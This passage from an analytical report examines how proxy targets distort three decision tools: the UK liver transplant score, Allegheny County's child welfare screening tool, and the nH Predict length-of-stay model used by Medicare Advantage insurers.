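However, counting more years would not necessarily rank the youngest patients first. In the same study, a transplant added 4.93 years at ages 18 to 29, compared with 6.43 years at 30 to 49 and 6.30 at 50 to 69. The youngest patients gained less because they lived longest without a transplant, at 7.64 years. But even this study's follow-up ended long before most young recipients would die, so its figures also leave out many of the years they gain.

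### Effects on younger patients and patients with cancer

After the scheme began, liver allocation shifted from younger to older patients. In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) modelled how the score treats age and found that the predicted benefit rises as patients get older. They compared patients using UKELD, the UK's standard measure of liver disease severity. Older patients whose disease was too mild for the UK list could score higher than many younger patients with a UKELD above 60, which indicates high urgency. The five-year limit probably contributes to this, because older people are more likely to die soon without a transplant, which raises their scores, while most of the extra years that younger people gain fall outside the limit.

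TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* recounts a 2023 BBC report of NHS figures showing that younger patients waited on average 156 days longer than patients over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it had to make difficult choices to save as many lives as possible, according to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*. A difference in waiting times is weak evidence of unfairness, because any scheme that puts urgent cases first makes less urgent ones wait longer. Attia and colleagues also note that death rates became equal across the age range after the change, which supports the agency. Their comparison of patients by severity is harder for the agency to answer, because the younger patients in it were already very ill.

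In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues go further and write that some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant however ill they are. That may be true under the score alone, but a patient with a low score could still become super-urgent or receive a liver that the scheme does not allocate by score.

The other main complaint is that some patients with liver cancer score lower than similar patients without it, as Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. It is hard to see why a tumour should make waiting safer. NHS Blood and Transplant uses separate models for patients with and without cancer, so nothing in the calculation ensures that a tumour worsens the forecast for an otherwise identical patient.

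American data also cast doubt on the lower scores. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* compared adults on the US waiting list between 2010 and 2019, using the MELD score, which uses blood tests to estimate the risk of death. Except among the very sickest, patients with cancer gained more years from a transplant than patients without cancer who had the same MELD score. The study also concluded that, across the whole list, patients without cancer were likely to gain more because their livers were usually worse. A good score could therefore rank many cancer patients low, but it should not rank them below patients without cancer who are otherwise the same.

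NHS Blood and Transplant's own monitoring committee had already raised concerns about how few offers cancer patients were getting, according to *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the agency's paper for its Liver Advisory Group on updating the score. The paper also notes that the models dated from 2014. The agency updated the models' estimates on 4 October 2022. On 23 May 2023, the models for patients without cancer also stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. In 2025 the patient groups were still asking whether an adjustment for cancer patients had worked.

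### Did fewer people die waiting?

The case for the scheme began with a simulation by Allen and colleagues, who built their models from the UK's transplant records. For a separate set of patients, they simulated who would have received livers if patients were ranked by predicted survival without a transplant, by predicted survival after one, or by the difference between the two. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that ranking by the difference reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the most years of life overall. This result depends on how good the forecasts are, because nobody can observe how long a transplanted patient would have lived without the operation.

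The scheme's results in practice are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* gives the share of adults who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. This share varied from year to year, between 10 and 11 per cent before the change and between 6 and 12 per cent afterwards. Within two years of joining, it was 12 to 14 per cent before and 9 to 14 per cent afterwards. Some years were clearly better than before the change, but the worst were no better. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly.

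The scheme may have helped more than these figures suggest, because fewer livers were available. The UK carried out 1,017 liver transplants in the year before the change and about 883 a year over the next seven and a half years, a period that includes the pandemic. Keeping deaths roughly steady with 13 per cent fewer transplants would be an achievement. But transplant medicine also changed in other ways during those years, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of those changes from the effects of the scheme.

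The score also decides fewer transplants than participants in the public debate imply. In those seven and a half years, about 2,400 of some 6,600 transplants went to patients through the ranking by score.

### Who should come first?

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three possible goals for allocation. Putting the sickest patients first keeps deaths on the waiting list low, but they may not live as long after a transplant. Giving livers to the people who will live longest with them gets the most use from each organ, although some of those people could have waited. Ranking by benefit subtracts a patient's predicted survival without a transplant from their predicted survival with one, so a patient who would do well either way ranks low.

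According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, most countries rank patients mainly by urgency, usually with MELD or a similar score. Ranking by urgency requires only one short-term forecast. Ranking by benefit accounts for how much a transplant will help, but someone must decide how far ahead to look. One could reasonably argue that the 27-year-old in the example has the stronger claim because she has more life to gain, or that both patients have an equal claim to the next five years. The five-year limit is close to the second view, but the agency seems to have chosen it because it lacked data.

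Waiting time is easier to understand and check than predicted survival. Moon and Guha note that first come, first served is arguably procedurally fairer than ranking by need. Used alone, however, it would let patients who deteriorate quickly die while waiting behind patients who are stable. The UK uses waiting time for super-urgent patients, who are all in immediate danger, and for patients with variant syndromes, whose reasons for needing a transplant are poorly reflected in their risk of death.

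None of the three goals covers how patients live while they wait. One patient told the seven groups that by the second year of a three-year wait, "I wasn't living; I was existing." Another had planned suicide. The groups want quality of life to count in the ranking, which would bring the proxy closer to patients' needs. But quality of life has no well-tested measure for this purpose, and doctors would have a reason to describe their patients' suffering in the strongest terms.

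A BMJ blog post argues that allocation algorithms are useful partly because they force people to state their values and how much weight each one carries. The UK score only partly supports this argument. Its aim is public, but a choice that matters a great deal to younger patients looks like a technical setting, and the patient groups say that the weights on individual characteristics are unclear. Returning to ranking by urgency would still involve a formula, since UKELD is also a statistical score.

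### Better ranking or more livers

An organisation with too little to go round can improve its predictions or try to serve more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, offer a way to compare the two. Let V be the total good a programme does, α the share of people it can serve and γ² the accuracy of its predictions, measured as the share of the variation in need that they explain. The comparison is between

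∂V/∂α and ∂V/∂γ²

which are the gains from a small increase in places and from a small increase in accuracy. The planner then weighs each gain against its cost.

They tried this approach on a hypothetical cash transfer programme, using survey data from 4,694 Ethiopian households. Collecting the data needed to assess a household cost $13, and each payment was $100. When the goal was to reach as many poor households as possible, adding places did far more good than collecting more data, but it also cost more, and a typical programme already had the balance about right. When helping the very poorest counted for more, collecting data took priority. The answer therefore depended on the programme's goal, which organisations often choose somewhat arbitrarily.

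In German records of job seekers, a person's past dealings with the employment agency provided most of the information useful for predicting who would stay unemployed. Further data added little, and helping more people became a better option than adding data. Allocating livers is a different problem, but the German result is a reason to check how much of the 22-characteristic score a shorter, clearer score could reproduce.

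Better ranking is most useful when the existing order is close to random, or when a mistake about who comes first is very harmful, as it is in liver allocation. But ranking only decides who gets a liver, while every additional liver allows another transplant under any ranking rule. Supply has been under pressure, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *International experts advise on action to support more families to say yes* (2026) reports that the share of families who consent to donation has fallen from 68 per cent before the pandemic to 59 per cent.

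Donors after circulatory death, whose hearts have stopped before surgeons remove the organs, offer more room for improvement. Over the seven and a half years, the agency offered about 6,700 livers from these donors. Surgeons transplanted about a quarter of them, compared with about four fifths of the livers from donors after brain death. Raising the share from a quarter by ten percentage points would have provided roughly 90 more transplants a year, an increase of about 10 per cent. A technique that lets surgeons assess how well a liver works before they remove it could help. NICE's *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants* says that UK governments have funded it since April 2026 and that all ten retrieval centres should offer it by 2027.

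The rules of the queue also affect who gets a liver. Surgeons can split some livers between two patients, usually a child and an adult, and the policy requires the agency to offer suitable livers for splitting. The one-in-ten draw for variant syndromes works like the reserved shares that Moon and Guha compare with strict ranking. In their example from a North American city's homeless shelters, 5 per cent of residents get housing. Under strict priority for families, refugees are 26 per cent more likely than others to be housed, at rates of 5.5 and 4.4 per cent. That difference of about one percentage point may seem small to an official, but a person in the queue sees someone else with much better odds. Reserving 30 per cent of places for single adults reduces the relative gap to 13 per cent.

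### Who could change the score

NHS Blood and Transplant designed the score itself, so it did not need a vendor's permission to change it. Its Liver Advisory Group writes the allocation policy, and an internal governance group approves it. On 11 September 2019 an untested software change altered which patients appeared in the ranking, and the agency removed it eight days later. Planned improvements have taken much longer. In September 2025 PSC Support, a charity for people with the bile duct disease primary sclerosing cholangitis, complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been implemented.

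Surgeons can refuse a liver offered to a named patient, but they cannot give it to someone else on their own list whom they consider more urgent. They have more freedom with livers from donors after circulatory death, because the agency offers these to transplant centres and each centre chooses the recipient. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a review of the scheme, calls this route a lifeline for some of the charity's patients. But these livers carry about twice the risk of failure, so a young patient with a low score may receive a riskier organ that has to last for decades.

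Patients could do very little about their ranking. An appeals panel can admit people who fall outside the usual criteria for joining the list, but a successful appeal gives them no priority once they are on it. PSC Support says that patients are anxious and frustrated because they cannot understand or query their position.

PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme Introduced* records that the agency wrote to waiting patients about the new scheme in 2018. The concern about cancer patients appeared in advisory group papers, which few patients are likely to read. Wider attention came in 2023, with the letter by Attia, Rowe and colleagues in the Lancet in March, the BBC report that summer and a Financial Times investigation in November.

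The agency then reviewed the scheme and consulted patients. According to PSC Support, the draft report of September 2025 recommended a score based on need that would include quality of life, and advised against using age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed an appeals process for priority and a tool for people to calculate their scores. This would move the scheme away from ranking by benefit. A score based on need would still have to avoid using age as a proxy for urgency.

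Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, a co-author of both critical papers, would lead the work to implement it with Lisa Mumford. The agency does not appear to have started using a new liver score by December 2026. That month, it changed its rules for hearts after doctors and families objected that children waited five times as long as adults. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week.

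## Foster placement used as a measure of child abuse in Allegheny County

The child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a score that predicts whether a child will be removed to foster care, an outcome the agency helps bring about. The UK's liver score, by contrast, predicts how long patients will live.

Allegheny County has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports about children to investigate. Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology led the academic team that built it, which included Emily Putnam-Hornstein of the University of Southern California. Los Angeles County and several counties in Colorado have since adopted similar tools.

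### From a phone call to a score

A case begins when someone, such as a teacher or a neighbour, calls the county's hotline about a child. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) reports 15,000 calls a year. State law requires the agency to investigate allegations of physical or sexual abuse. The agency can investigate or dismiss other reports, which concern matters such as neglect, truancy and parents' drug use. These made up 79 per cent of the total in 2017, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The tool informs only the decisions about whether to investigate these other reports. NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* describes neglect cases that range from inadequate housing to poor hygiene.

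The screener takes down the caller's account, looks up everyone in the household in the county's records, and runs the tool. The developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014, using about 800 items of administrative data. It consisted of two models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the agency did not investigate, which the county calls re-referral. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the agency did investigate. The software turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the screener only the highest one:

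S = max(R₁, P₁, R₂, P₂, …)

Each child in a report has a re-referral score and a placement score. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a family in which one child scores 1 for re-referral and 15 for placement, and the other scores 10 and 3. The screener would see a 15 for the whole family, the highest of the four scores.

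Under earlier rules, a placement score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory" recommendation to investigate, which only a supervisor could overrule. The software now defaults to an investigation at scores of 18 to 20 if any child is under 16, and to dismissal at scores of 1 to 12 if every child is at least seven (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Supervisors can override either default. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

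### What a placement records

The county's website describes what the score predicts in two ways. One page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Another page with the same title says child safety is the tool's "singular goal" but describes the score as a prediction of "future involvement in child welfare". The second description is more accurate. The two outcomes differ because the agency can be unaware of harm to a child or become involved with a child who has not been harmed.

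Foster placement is still worth considering as a proxy for child abuse. A judge has to order the removal, so placement is a stricter test than a neighbour's complaint or a caseworker's suspicion. The county also has records of placements, whereas much abuse is never discovered.

Whether a child is placed in foster care depends on what the agency does as well as on whether the child was abused. Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in 2021. One screener said the agency's involvement inevitably raises the risk of removal, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children". Another said many placements follow a conflict between a parent and child, with no abuse involved. Other children are in real danger but are not placed, because foster care is the wrong response.

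Using foster placement to measure abuse could distort the risk score. Suppose the agency investigates 1,000 children in each of two groups, and 100 children in each group are in serious danger. In the first group, many families can pay for private treatment or have a grandparent who can move in, so the court places only 20 children in foster care. In the second group, it places 40. A model that predicts placement perfectly will put the average risk at 2 per cent in the first group and 4 per cent in the second, although the same number of children are in serious danger in each.

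The American hospital score had the same label bias, but it harmed patients whose low scores kept them from getting help. In Allegheny County, a high score leads to an investigation, so the families harmed are those whose risk the proxy overstates.

Re-referral was a weaker proxy than foster placement because it depends on who chooses to make a report. Screeners told Cheng and colleagues about separated parents who repeatedly reported each other in retaliation. A second report may also be unrelated to the first. One supervisor gave the hypothetical example of a first call about a mother smoking near her newborn and a second about her beating a ten-year-old. The county dropped re-referral from the second version of the tool in 2018 because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect.

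### Families with more records

The first version of the screening tool used data on earlier child welfare cases, criminal records, public assistance, and publicly funded mental health and addiction treatment. Therapy that a parent paid for privately did not appear in these records. Six of the nine screeners and three of the four supervisors thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services and too low if they had little.

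The county has replied that, for 45 per cent of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families had without benefits. This shows that benefits did not always raise the score, but a family on benefits is also more likely to have other public records that could raise it. The second version of the model stopped using public assistance and added birth records. It is hard to say how much this helped, because a model can often recover much the same information from its remaining inputs.

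Missing records can also put a child in danger. In its first four months, the tool scored a report only if one of the children already had a county identification number. Newborns, who are among the children most at risk, often had none, even when the county knew a lot about their parents. From December 2016, a match with any adult in the household was enough.

A family may have few records because nobody reported it. Cheng and colleagues watched a screener review the case of a 15-year-old boy who needed nine root canals and seven fillings. His dentist had spent five years trying to get him to come in but had not reported the family. The screener attributed this to the boy being white.

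### A needless investigation or a child in danger

If the score is too high, officials may needlessly question parents and children about their home life, and if it is too low, the agency may leave a child in danger. The child suffers nearly all the harm from a wrong dismissal and cannot realistically appeal. Officials probably fear this error more, because a death after a dismissed report makes the news and a needless visit rarely does.

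An investigation can also lead to useful services, so a high score is not always bad for a family. But most investigations lead to none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the share of investigated reports ending with no service and no link to an open case fell from 63 per cent before the county introduced the tool to 56 per cent afterwards.

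The agency investigated about 45 per cent of discretionary reports both before and after the change, probably because it has a limited number of investigators. The tool therefore mainly affects which families they visit.

### Whether workers catch wrong scores

Laws that require human oversight of automated decisions assume that people can spot a machine's mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues were able to test this because, for more than a year after the launch, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, and screeners sometimes saw wrong scores. The researchers later recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports in which staff were free to decide, and compared them with the scores screeners had seen.

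Screeners used the tool but also used their own judgement. Among cases that qualified for a mandatory recommendation, or would have qualified before the launch, the share the agency investigated rose from 58 per cent before the launch to 71 per cent afterwards. When the screen showed a mandatory recommendation, the agency investigated 66 per cent of the time, but this fell to 57 per cent when the recommendation was a mistake.

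The screeners were especially good at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. Investigators, who saw no scores, then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The screeners had evidently found real problems that the displayed scores did not reflect.

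Human reviewers were worse at noticing scores that were too high than scores that were too low, and clearly corrected for inflated scores only in the highest band. Human review therefore gave little protection to families that the glitch made look moderately risky. Most of the errors were small. Some recalculated scores may have reflected changes made to the records after the original decision, though the researchers thought these changes mattered less than the faulty queries.

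The study's main limitation is that it counts a score as correct if it matches what the model should have produced. The recalculated scores still predicted placements and re-referrals, so although the study shows that screeners can make up for missing data, it cannot show whether they make up for a poor target variable.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners did well partly because they could still see the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed. Newer staff lack that experience. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than senior workers' did. If experience without the tool did help the screeners, this safeguard will weaken as experienced staff leave.

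According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. Few understood how it calculated a score, and some reran it with slightly different data to find out. Supervisors still overrule it often. The county reports that they followed 61 per cent of mandatory recommendations between December 2016 and November 2018, but Cheng and colleagues, who counted children and used the recalculated scores, found that supervisors overrode the tool for only 21 per cent of the children it had flagged.

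### The racial gap and the county's reply

Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions staff made using the tool between August 2016 and May 2018 with what would have happened based on the tool's score alone, assuming that every family with a score of 15 or more was investigated. Under that rule, 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of white children would have been investigated, a gap of 20 percentage points. When staff made the decisions using the tool, the gap was 9 points.

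In April 2022 the county told the researchers that it used different data for its own analysis and that one of the identifiers they had used contained errors. It then sent them new files, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

| | Original data | County's new data |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone: Black and white children investigated | 71.0% and 51.0% | 67.9% and 50.0% |
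| Staff with the tool | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% and 41.2% | 50.5% and 42.7% |
| Accuracy of the tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy of staff with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The main finding held up in the new data, although the comparison is less even because the hypothetical rule now investigates about 59 per cent of these children and the staff investigated only 47 per cent. A stricter rule would still leave a wider racial gap than the staff's decisions did. The mandatory recommendation alone covered 32.5 per cent of Black children and 20.8 per cent of white children, a gap of 11.7 points, compared with 7.1 points for the staff. The county has never proposed to let the tool decide alone, so these figures show a risk of automation and do not measure the tool's actual effect on families.

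The comparison of accuracy reversed, and Stapleton and colleagues concluded that the data could not show whether the tool or the staff were more accurate. Even this comparison relied on the kind of outcome the tool predicts, because it counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child later entered foster care or someone reported the child again. The screeners were mostly trying to judge other things, such as whether there was food in the house that day.

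The racial gap shrank modestly in both sets of data after the tool was introduced, from 11.3 to 9 points in the original data and from 7.8 to 7.1 in the new data. The county cites a more favourable analysis, in which the gap among the highest-scoring reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 points. That analysis used reports the tool did not affect as a comparison, which makes it stronger than a simple before-and-after count, but two of its three authors had helped build the tool.

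Both results may be right. The favourable analysis compares Black and white children with similar scores. If scores overstate the danger to Black children, staff who treat equal scores equally will still investigate too many Black families.

### What the evaluations found

The county commissioned an independent evaluation from researchers at Stanford. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children reported in the 19 months before the tool's launch with about 34,000 reported in the 18 months after it was fully in use. It adjusted for existing trends and for changes in the kinds of families reported.

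After the launch, a larger share of investigations led to further action or to another report within two months, which the evaluators took as a sign that the agency was choosing the right families to investigate. The improvement partly faded, and it faded faster among Black children, leaving no significant overall gain for them. Decisions to dismiss reports may have become slightly less accurate, mostly for children aged four to six. The 11 screeners who handled enough cases both before and after the launch showed no sign of becoming more consistent with one another, though the sample was too small to detect anything but a large change.

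In its summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services emphasised the more favourable findings, including a smaller racial gap in the share of children for whom it opened a case. The gap narrowed partly because the agency opened more cases for white children. The value of this change depends on whether those children needed help, which the evaluation did not measure independently. The evaluation also counted a new report as evidence of need, the same proxy the county had just removed from the tool.

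The agency changed other rules at the same time. It had sent someone to check on any household with a child under seven before dismissing a report, but it lowered this age limit to four. This change could explain the worse results for children aged four to six, and it makes the tool's effect harder to isolate.

Later studies of related tools in Colorado had mixed results. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in Larimer County. Their paper, *Better Together?* (2025), explains that the tool predicts removal within two years, mostly from the household's past contact with child protection, and does not use what the caller said. Allegheny County Department of Human Services credits the trial with halving the gap between Black and white children in investigations and reducing the gap in hospital admissions for injuries by 56 per cent. The second result is especially valuable because child protection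 workers do not decide who goes to hospital. However, a smaller gap does not by itself mean that fewer children were hurt.

In Douglas County, scores hardly affected decisions. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports, with some teams randomly assigned to see a score. The teams welcomed scores that matched their own judgement and ignored those in the middle of the range. They usually explained away a score that conflicted with their judgement, for example by saying that it gave too much weight to a parent's history. A high score changed the decision in only two cases. The meetings took place soon after the tool was introduced, and the workers knew the researchers were recording them, so workers may behave differently elsewhere.

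Nearly eight years after Allegheny County introduced its tool, the county still listed evaluating the tool's effect on child safety as a future task.

### The case against deciding by prediction

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan make a broader case against such tools in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They are concerned with systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. Their argument runs as follows:

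1. Developers justify these systems by claiming that they are accurate, fair and efficient.
2. The same seven faults undermine these claims in all eight of the prominent systems the authors examined, one of which is Allegheny's.
3. Redesigning the systems does not easily remove the faults.
4. Because the decisions can do serious harm, developers should have to show that a system is justified before anyone uses it.

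The authors conclude that these systems fail on their own terms, because the faults undermine the very benefits their developers promise.

Of the seven faults, the mismatch between target and goal is probably the most serious in Allegheny County. The gap between prediction and decision matters too, because a screener can know that a child is likely to enter foster care without knowing whether an investigation would make the child safer. A third fault is that the people in the training data differ from the people the system scores. The first models were trained on reports made before 2015, when the state's expanded duty to report suspected abuse took effect.

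The paper also argues that nobody can predict people's lives accurately, with or without machine learning. In Douglas County, children with the top score had a 35 per cent chance of placement within two years, so most of them would stay at home. The objection is weaker against a tool that only has to set priorities. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 per cent chance of placement, and that difference could help a screener with too many reports if placement were a sound measure of danger.

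Technical adjustments cannot remove disparities that begin outside the model, such as those caused by neighbours being quicker to report Black families. Giving people a real chance to contest a prediction takes staff time and reduces the savings from automation. Families in Allegheny County have little chance to do so. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that they and their lawyers could not see the scores. People also change their behaviour in response to a system. A parent who believes that treatment at a public clinic will raise the family's score has a reason to avoid it, which could leave the child worse off.

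The third premise is the most open to challenge. The county redesigned its tool and dropped re-referral and public assistance, but it kept foster placement as a measure of child abuse. That choice causes the tool's most serious faults.

### What unaided screening was like

The developers mainly reply that the agency has to choose among reports somehow, and that people did it badly. Liu and colleagues similarly recommend comparing a system with what the organisation would do without it. Before 2016, screeners in Allegheny County had access to much of the same data but no practical way to read it all. Erin Dalton, the county's director of human services, has said that workers should not have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information".

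According to the county, screeners used to investigate almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismiss one in four of the highest-risk ones. The county measured risk with the tool's own score, so these figures are partly circular as evidence of poor screening. *Using Predictive Modeling to Improve Child Welfare Decision Making in Allegheny County*, a set of slides by Culhane (2017), reports, crediting Dalton, that four in five of the children in the county who died or nearly died of abuse had been the subject of a report that the agency did not investigate. This shows that screening failed some children, but not that a placement score would have picked them out from the thousands of other children whose reports the agency dismissed.

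Many agencies use a checklist instead of a predictive model, most commonly Structured Decision Making. In a Californian comparison, 74.9 per cent of the children whom a model ranked as very high risk went into foster care, against 50.3 per cent of an equally large group chosen by the checklist. The rates of confirmed abuse allegations were 33.0 and 12.8 per cent respectively. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped write the study, and both foster placements and confirmed allegations depend on what the agency chose to investigate. But a gap this large suggests that the checklist was missing useful information.

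The best evidence for the developers is a separate finding that children with higher scores on the second version of the tool are also hospitalized for injuries at higher rates. The score must therefore reflect some real danger, though it could still overstate the danger to one group of children relative to another.

An ethical review commissioned by the county argued that it is hard to object to using the most accurate tool available. That argument holds only if the tool is more accurate than the staff, which the reanalysis of the county's data could not establish. On present evidence, there is a reasonable but unproven case for using the tool to help experienced screeners, and a poor case for letting it decide alone.

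### Oregon stopped and Allegheny continued

In 2018 Oregon introduced a hotline screening tool inspired by Allegheny's. In June 2022 the Associated Press reported that the state would stop using it at the end of that month, to reduce disparities in which families it investigated. The decision came weeks after the agency reported the findings about racial disparity in Allegheny County. Oregon officials referred to an "extensive analysis", but a spokesman would not elaborate on the disparities. California's social services department had already abandoned plans for its own tool, partly because of concerns about racial equity.

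Oregon replaced its tool with Structured Decision Making, the checklist that had done worse in the California comparison. This was not necessarily a mistake, since a checklist can cover the child's present situation with questions that parents can understand. But checklists also rely on subjective answers, and Oregon did not publish evidence that the new method was fairer or kept children safer.

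Both agencies could keep or withdraw their tools without a court order. Allegheny County kept its tool, and its website still describes it as in use.

In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the Allegheny tool discriminated against families with disabilities. A disability could affect a score through, for example, records of mental health treatment, which the first version used. As of December 2026, the department does not appear to have announced any findings or brought a case.

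## Predicted length of stay used to end rehabilitation cover in Medicare Advantage

American health insurers predict how long an elderly patient will stay in a nursing facility and also decide how many days they will pay for, much as Allegheny County predicts foster placements and also helps to decide which children are placed. The best-known tool for predicting these stays is nH Predict. It belongs to UnitedHealth Group through its subsidiary Optum, which also sold the hospital score based on spending.

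### Why a shorter stay saves the insurer money

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. In traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals and other providers directly. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a set sum for each member, and the insurer pays for the member's care. The insurer must cover everything that traditional Medicare covers except hospice care. By 2023 more than 30 million people, more than half of those eligible, had joined such a plan, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). The subcommittee's majority staff based the report on more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS.

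After a fall or a stroke, many patients go from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and physiotherapy until they can manage at home. In 2022 the average stay cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, while 30 days of home visits cost about $1,907. Medicare Advantage insurers negotiate their own rates, so the amount they save when a patient goes home instead will differ. But the government does not pay them more when a member stays longer, so they keep the money for each day they do not cover.

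CVS reported in an internal presentation from May 2019 that it had saved more than $660 million the previous year by refusing requests for inpatient facilities. By March 2022 the company had shelved a plan to review fewer requests, because the loss of savings was "too large to move forward".

The insurers' decisions could still be right despite this incentive. Traditional Medicare pays nursing facilities by the day, which gives them a reason to keep patients too long. Some studies, mostly using data from 2018 or earlier, found that Medicare Advantage patients did as well as others or better with less of this care. An insurer that could identify unnecessary days would help its members, since few people want to stay in a nursing facility longer than they need to.

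### What nH Predict estimates

The care management company naviHealth developed nH Predict, and Optum bought naviHealth in May 2020. The tool compares a new patient with past patients and estimates how many days of care the new one should need. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, puts the database at about six million patients. (Wendell Potter is a prominent critic of the insurance industry.)

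The subcommittee obtained one of the tool's forecasts, for a patient who entered a skilled nursing facility on 3 June 2019. It projected 16.6 days of care, based on the experience of "similar patients". The patient's lawyer said naviHealth refused further cover on the 17th day.

An invented example shows why such a forecast is a poor guide to when care should stop. Suppose that ten similar patients need 8, 10, 12, 13, 14, 16, 18, 20, 25 and 30 days. The average is 16.6 days, so a forecast of 16.6 is exactly right for the group. If the insurer stops paying after day 17, six patients are unaffected because they have already gone home, but the other four lose 1, 3, 8 and 13 days of cover. A forecast that is too long costs the insurer little, since the patient leaves anyway, while one that is too short leaves a slow healer with the bill.

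Past stays are also a flawed target variable, because they record how long people stayed rather than how long they needed to. Traditional Medicare makes patients share the cost after 20 days in a facility and limits cover to 100 days. Some patients presumably left on day 20 because they could not afford day 21, and others left because an insurer had stopped paying. In the data, they may look much like patients who had recovered, so a model trained on their stays treats the effects of old limits on cover as recovery times.

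The problem can grow with each round of training. In the example, ending cover after day 17 reduces the average recorded stay from 16.6 days to 14.1. If the insurer retrained the model on those records and stopped paying after day 14 for ten more patients with the same needs, the average would fall to 12.7. It is unclear whether naviHealth ever retrained nH Predict on stays that it had helped to shorten.

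### How the forecast became a staff target

A rough forecast can still help with planning. A social worker who knows that a patient will probably go home in the third week can arrange a ramp or a home helper in the second. The forecast is more dangerous when an employer expects its staff to make it come true. Potter, citing the health news site STAT, writes that naviHealth's target for 2023 was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Patients suing Humana, another naviHealth customer, allege that Humana had the same target and dismissed employees who deviated from the estimates, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Humana used AI tool from UnitedHealth to deny Medicare Advantage claims*.

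One per cent of 16.6 days is four hours. If the target applied to the average for a worker's whole caseload, long stays could offset short ones, but chance would still make it very hard to meet. The stays in the example have a standard deviation, σ, of 6.5 days. The average of n such stays typically differs from the expected average by

σ/√n

For this to fall to 1 per cent of 16.6 days, n must be about 1,500. So even if the forecasts were right on average, a worker with a few dozen patients could reliably meet the target only by influencing when those patients left.

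A target of matching the predicted length of stay also makes it impossible to check the predictions against actual stays. If staff work to meet the target, the stays will match whether or not the predictions were any good, which is an example of Goodhart's law. The target also discourages staff from overriding a prediction, because a worker who thinks a patient needs another week has to risk missing the target to say so.

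UnitedHealth disputes this account of the tool. In the *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company and its subsidiaries deny every allegation they do not expressly admit. The usual defence, which Becker's Payer Issues also reported, is that nH Predict is not used to make coverage determinations. All three insurers told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that only physicians could issue a final refusal on medical grounds.

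Even if a doctor signs every refusal, the forecast may still have a great deal of influence, because the projected date can determine which cases reach the doctor and when. Assessing that influence would require knowing how often doctors extend cover beyond the projected date, and whether anyone penalises the staff who ask them to.

### What the Senate figures show

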